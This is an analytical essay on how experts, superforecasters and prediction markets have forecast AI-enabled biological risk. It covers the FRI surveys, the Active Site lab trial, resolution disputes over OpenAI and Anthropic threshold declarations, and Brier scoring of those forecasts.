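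The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if models could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters reacted less strongly to that condition. Forecasting AI Futures gives their medians as 0.38% without it and 0.7% with it.

The superforecasters were more worried about practical help. In one scenario, models enabled 10% of non-experts to make a living virus, wrote plausible attack plans and nearly always helped people obtain DNA that could be misused. Under that scenario, the superforecasters' median forecast was 3%, higher than the experts' 2.3%. They seem to have doubted that an exam result would translate into real danger, which is reasonable because people and models performed so differently in exams and in the laboratory.

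The experts' answers are harder to reconcile. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make the virus, but at 1.5% for a good score on a written test, even though the first ability is surely more dangerous. This is most likely because people find it hard to distinguish between such small probabilities, so a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point between two scenarios means very little.

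Most experts expected the abilities in these scenarios to arrive between 2030 and 2040. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought models would not match the virologists until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that o3 already matched them. The model was released in April 2025, about two months after the survey ended.

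Someone who forecast an overall risk of 0.3% and a risk of 1.5% with the ability should have raised their overall estimate about fivefold, to 1.5%, after learning about o3. Under the formula above, those two forecasts are compatible only if the ability has at most a 20% chance of arriving, or about 8% if the risk without it is 0.2%. Medians don't have to satisfy the formula exactly, because the median forecaster can be a different person for each question.

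FRI's next panel answered after the virology result was public, and its median for a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The forecasters were not necessarily inconsistent, because the panels consisted of different people and developers had added safeguards in the meantime. Still, an ability may seem more frightening as a hypothetical than after it has arrived without a disaster.

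In the study's most encouraging result, experts estimated that two safeguards would remove about 90% of the risk added if half of non-experts could make the virus. The first was keeping frontier models closed and protected against jailbreaks, and the second was major economies requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. With both in place, the median expert's estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. But developers continue to release capable open-weight models, so the lower estimate depends on stricter rules than those now in force.

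### Predicting the Active Site trial

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes FRI's second study. Before Active Site's 2025 trial of novices in a laboratory produced results, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many participants would complete the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With models | Gap |
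|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. The virologists were furthest off, but mostly because they overestimated beginners. After years of laboratory work, they may have forgotten how hard it was to learn. They expected models to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double.

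The ranking of the groups is less certain than it looks. Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their forecasters, and the order stayed the same in a little over 75% of the samples. The trial was also small, and its 95% interval extends to a 6.9-point benefit from models. The superforecasters' forecast of 8 points was therefore only just outside the interval, while the full group's forecast of 15 points was far outside it.

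Three months later, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and answered again. For the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results.

That change is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range was much narrower in the second survey, which Parry and colleagues interpret as growing consensus. But participants had seen each other's forecasts, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the new median is right.

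The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7% if 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. A fivefold uplift in laboratory success would therefore only about double the estimated risk. This makes sense because someone who succeeds in the laboratory must also intend to attack and complete the other stages, and the estimate includes accidents unrelated to novices.

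They considered such a result unlikely. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with access to models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The 2030 figure is less than half what the panel originally predicted for 2025. This drop may be an overreaction to one small trial, especially since the reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND found that newer models give better advice.

### Two errors in opposite directions

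The first panel expected models to take much longer to do well on a test than they did. The second overestimated how much models would help people in a laboratory. Both errors could come from assuming that test scores and practical help rise together. Someone who assumes this and thinks expert-level help is far away will expect high scores to be far away too. Once models achieve high scores, the same person will expect them to provide expert-level help.

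The errors push a forecast of the novice threshold in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. A forecaster would do better to correct them separately, by expecting test results earlier and assuming that a given result means less help for novices. The evidence for the second correction is much weaker, because it comes from one trial of models that are now more than a year old.

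It is also unclear whose judgement to trust. Superforecasters did best on the Active Site trial, but their record comes mostly from questions settled within about a year. The workshop report leaves open whether they can usefully estimate how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack, and the steps of a biological attack are no easier to observe.

If the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of a year without one is 99.7%, and if the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 98.5%. Decades could therefore pass before the record favoured either estimate. Forecasts of intermediate results, such as test scores and trials, are the only ones people can check soon enough to learn from.

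### Betting on declarations

A company's announcement that a model has reached a threshold should be easier to check, since anyone can read it. On Manifold, a prediction market, people bet play money on questions such as whether a company will make such an announcement, and the price serves as a probability. Metaculus combines the probabilities its forecasters submit.

In the second half of 2025, Forecasting AI Futures quoted three such probabilities for the end of the year: 65% that OpenAI would report a model as High on CBRN, 37% that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 model, and 7% that it would announce an ASL-4 model. Anthropic had already applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High. The first two probabilities were therefore mostly guesses about whether a precautionary determination would count.

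The OpenAI question came from a survey by AI Digest, a site that publishes explanations of AI progress. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its CBRN category with a biological and chemical one. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) said in *AI 2025 Forecasts* the next month that they would therefore have to resolve (settle) the question as ambiguous. It was eventually resolved as Yes because, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old definition of High by giving meaningful help to people with basic training.

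Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) used the same wording and initially had a forecast of 40% from nine forecasters. In July 2026, more than six months after the deadline, the question was still unresolved, with a forecast of 10%. Metaculus had resolved the matching questions on cybersecurity and model autonomy as Yes.

The ASL-3 question was harder to resolve. Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required Anthropic to say so "clearly, credibly, and without hedging". The price was 72% before Anthropic released Opus 4 and 89% afterwards. The market's creator was about to resolve it as Yes when a trader pointed out that Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had definitely passed the threshold. The creator agreed that this was hedging and waited. Anthropic made no firmer statement in 2025, so under the market's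 rules the answer should be No.

Other people judged the same event differently. Zvi Mowshowitz's Manifold market, *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, resolved Yes on 23 May 2025. Traders objected that Anthropic had acted only as a precaution, but the rules left the decision to Mowshowitz's judgement. One reply was that a model that needs ASL-3 precautions is an ASL-3 model. In a third market, Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies*, the creator decided to wait three months in case Anthropic reversed its provisional decision.

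The answer to Manifold's question *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* was No, because Anthropic made no such announcement in 2025.

### Brier scores

A Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

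| Question for the end of 2025 | Forecast | Score if Yes | Score if No | Answer under the question's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reports High on CBRN | 65% | 0.123 | 0.423 | Yes, according to AI Digest |
| Anthropic announces ASL-3 | 37% | 0.397 | 0.137 | No, because the statement was hedged |
| Anthropic announces ASL-4 | 7% | 0.865 | 0.005 | No |

With the answers in the last column, the average score is 0.088, which looks good. If precautionary determinations counted for both companies, it would be 0.175, and if they counted for neither, it would be 0.188. The average can therefore double without any change in the forecasts or in what the companies did.

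Even the best of these averages is little evidence of skill. The forecasters made the first two predictions after the main events, and it was easy to be right about ASL-4 with a few months left in the year. Three related questions are also far too few to judge any forecaster by.

AI Digest's survey is a better test because people answered it between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, well before either company acted. The median forecast among the 421 respondents was a 30% chance that OpenAI would rate a model High on CBRN. AI Digest has now resolved that question as Yes, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.49. The median forecasts for lower-level increases in cybersecurity and autonomy were 60% and 65%, and both increases happened. The average score for the three questions is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. AI Digest first planned to leave the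 CBRN question as ambiguous, and without that question the average is 0.141.

Three-quarters of these respondents saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human job would lead to extremely bad outcomes. But many argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, and they did not expect models to give novices meaningful help, which would have been enough by itself to reach the High threshold. Some may also have thought that OpenAI would be reluctant to report a dangerous ability.

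The forecasters did much better at predicting scores on several ordinary tests. They predicted that the best model would score 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. On a cybersecurity test, though, they predicted 62% and the result was 82%. They could extrapolate from recent scores on these tests, but they had no comparable series for OpenAI's decisions.

### Questions still open

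AI Digest is running another survey for 2026. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Nobody can score the answers until the year is over.

Several questions about Anthropic's next level run for longer. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) had a central estimate of 16 October 2027 for CBRN level 4, but from only three forecasters. Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, which had five traders, put the chance at 50% before the first half of 2028 and 48% before the second half. The chance for the later deadline should be at least as high, but nobody had bet enough to correct the mistake.

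Both questions also depend on labels that Anthropic has since abandoned. It replaced CBRN-4 with the narrower CB-2 in February 2026, and its current policy covers the old safety levels in an appendix. If Anthropic announces that a model has reached CB-2, someone will have to decide whether that counts as CBRN-4, much as AI Digest had to decide about OpenAI's renamed category.

FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, an AI-generated forecast, avoids this by accepting any equivalent threshold. It gives a 78% chance of Yes before 21 May 2027. The question also covers cybersecurity, automated AI research and the activation of equivalent safeguards, so the 78% is not the chance of a crossing in biology. The forecast rates safeguards for AI research as the most likely route to Yes, with biology secondary.

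According to the same forecast, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The answer to the question could still be No, because the statement was about the company as a whole and the question requires a particular model.

### Ånestrand's timeline against the record

Ånestrand also gave his own median dates for four abilities, including one that he thought models already had when he wrote. The table compares these dates with what developers had reported by November 2026.

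| Ability | Median date | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Helping experts acquire and use known weapons | Already reached in 2025 | Disputed |
| Helping novices do the same | Late 2025 | Precautionary determinations in May and July 2025, firm ones in September and November 2026 |
| Helping experts develop new weapons | Late 2026 | No developer has declared it |
| Helping novices develop new weapons | Early 2028 | Too early to judge |

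Ånestrand's evidence for the first was that o3 had outscored most virologists and, according to OpenAI, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. But Anthropic later judged that its own 2025 models could not meaningfully help skilled users with dangerous research. The two companies may have had different tasks in mind, since helping with a plan is easier than helping with research. Still, Ånestrand probably put too much weight on exam scores.

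For novices with known weapons, his date is about five to seven months after the precautionary determinations and nine to eleven months before the firm ones. The Active Site trial suggests that models did not give novices a large benefit in mid-2025, which makes an earlier crossing less likely. Late 2025 is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, because no one has published a laboratory trial of the models released around then.

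Whether Ånestrand's forecast about new weapons was accurate depends on how the capability is defined. He tied it to OpenAI's Critical level and to CBRN-4. Mythos 5 arguably came close to meeting the CBRN-4 definition in June 2026, a few months before the date he forecast, but Anthropic's models were still below the CB-2 threshold in September. FutureSearch reports that the newer Mythos 5.2 is also below that threshold because it keeps making errors of scientific judgement.

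His date for novices developing new weapons depends instead on his forecast for human-level AI. He compares the help novices would need to an expert virologist guiding a few biology graduates through original research by phone and email, and thinks a model that could do this would be close to matching humans in general. He therefore placed the date shortly before his median date for human-level AI, which was 2028, while stressing how uncertain he was. Evidence from biology can't do much to confirm or refute a date derived this way.

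He gave only medians for these abilities, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for them. A median of late 2026 means a 50% chance of a later date, so a miss of a few months would be only weak evidence against the forecast. The timeline would have been much easier to judge if he had published a probability for each year.

### Why a declaration is a different event

The chance that a developer declares a crossing depends on whether the model has the ability and on how much evidence the developer requires. Suppose forecasters agree on a 40% chance that Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, can significantly help novices. A cautious developer would declare a crossing 90% of the time if Larch had the ability, and 50% of the time if it didn't, because the tests couldn't rule the ability out. The chance of a declaration is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 66%. A developer that demanded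 strong proof might declare a crossing 30% of the time if Larch had the ability and 1% of the time if it didn't, which makes the chance of a declaration about 13%.

A declaration from the cautious developer would also be weaker evidence, raising the chance that Larch has the ability from 40% to only 55%, whereas one from the strict developer would raise it to 95%. A market price of 66% for a declaration by the cautious developer could therefore be exactly right even though most people doubted that the model was dangerous.

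By the same reasoning, if the strict developer makes no declaration, the chance that Larch has the ability falls only to about 32%. Developers have so far behaved more like the strict one on the novel-threat threshold, so the absence of a declaration in biology by the end of 2026 is weaker evidence against Ånestrand's date than it first appears.

Question writers could avoid some of the confusion by asking separately whether a company will activate safeguards, whether it will act as a precaution, and whether it will state without qualification that a model has the ability. They could also copy the threshold's definition into the question, so that the question still works if the company renames the threshold. Someone would still have to judge whether a model met the definition, and in the 2025 markets, reasonable people disagreed about this even after reading the same announcement.

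Forecasters can avoid relying on a developer's judgement by predicting the result of an experiment. FRI's panel has done this for a repeat of the Active Site trial. If someone runs the repeat and far more than 7% of participants with access to models succeed, the forecasters will have been wrong, regardless of what any developer announces.
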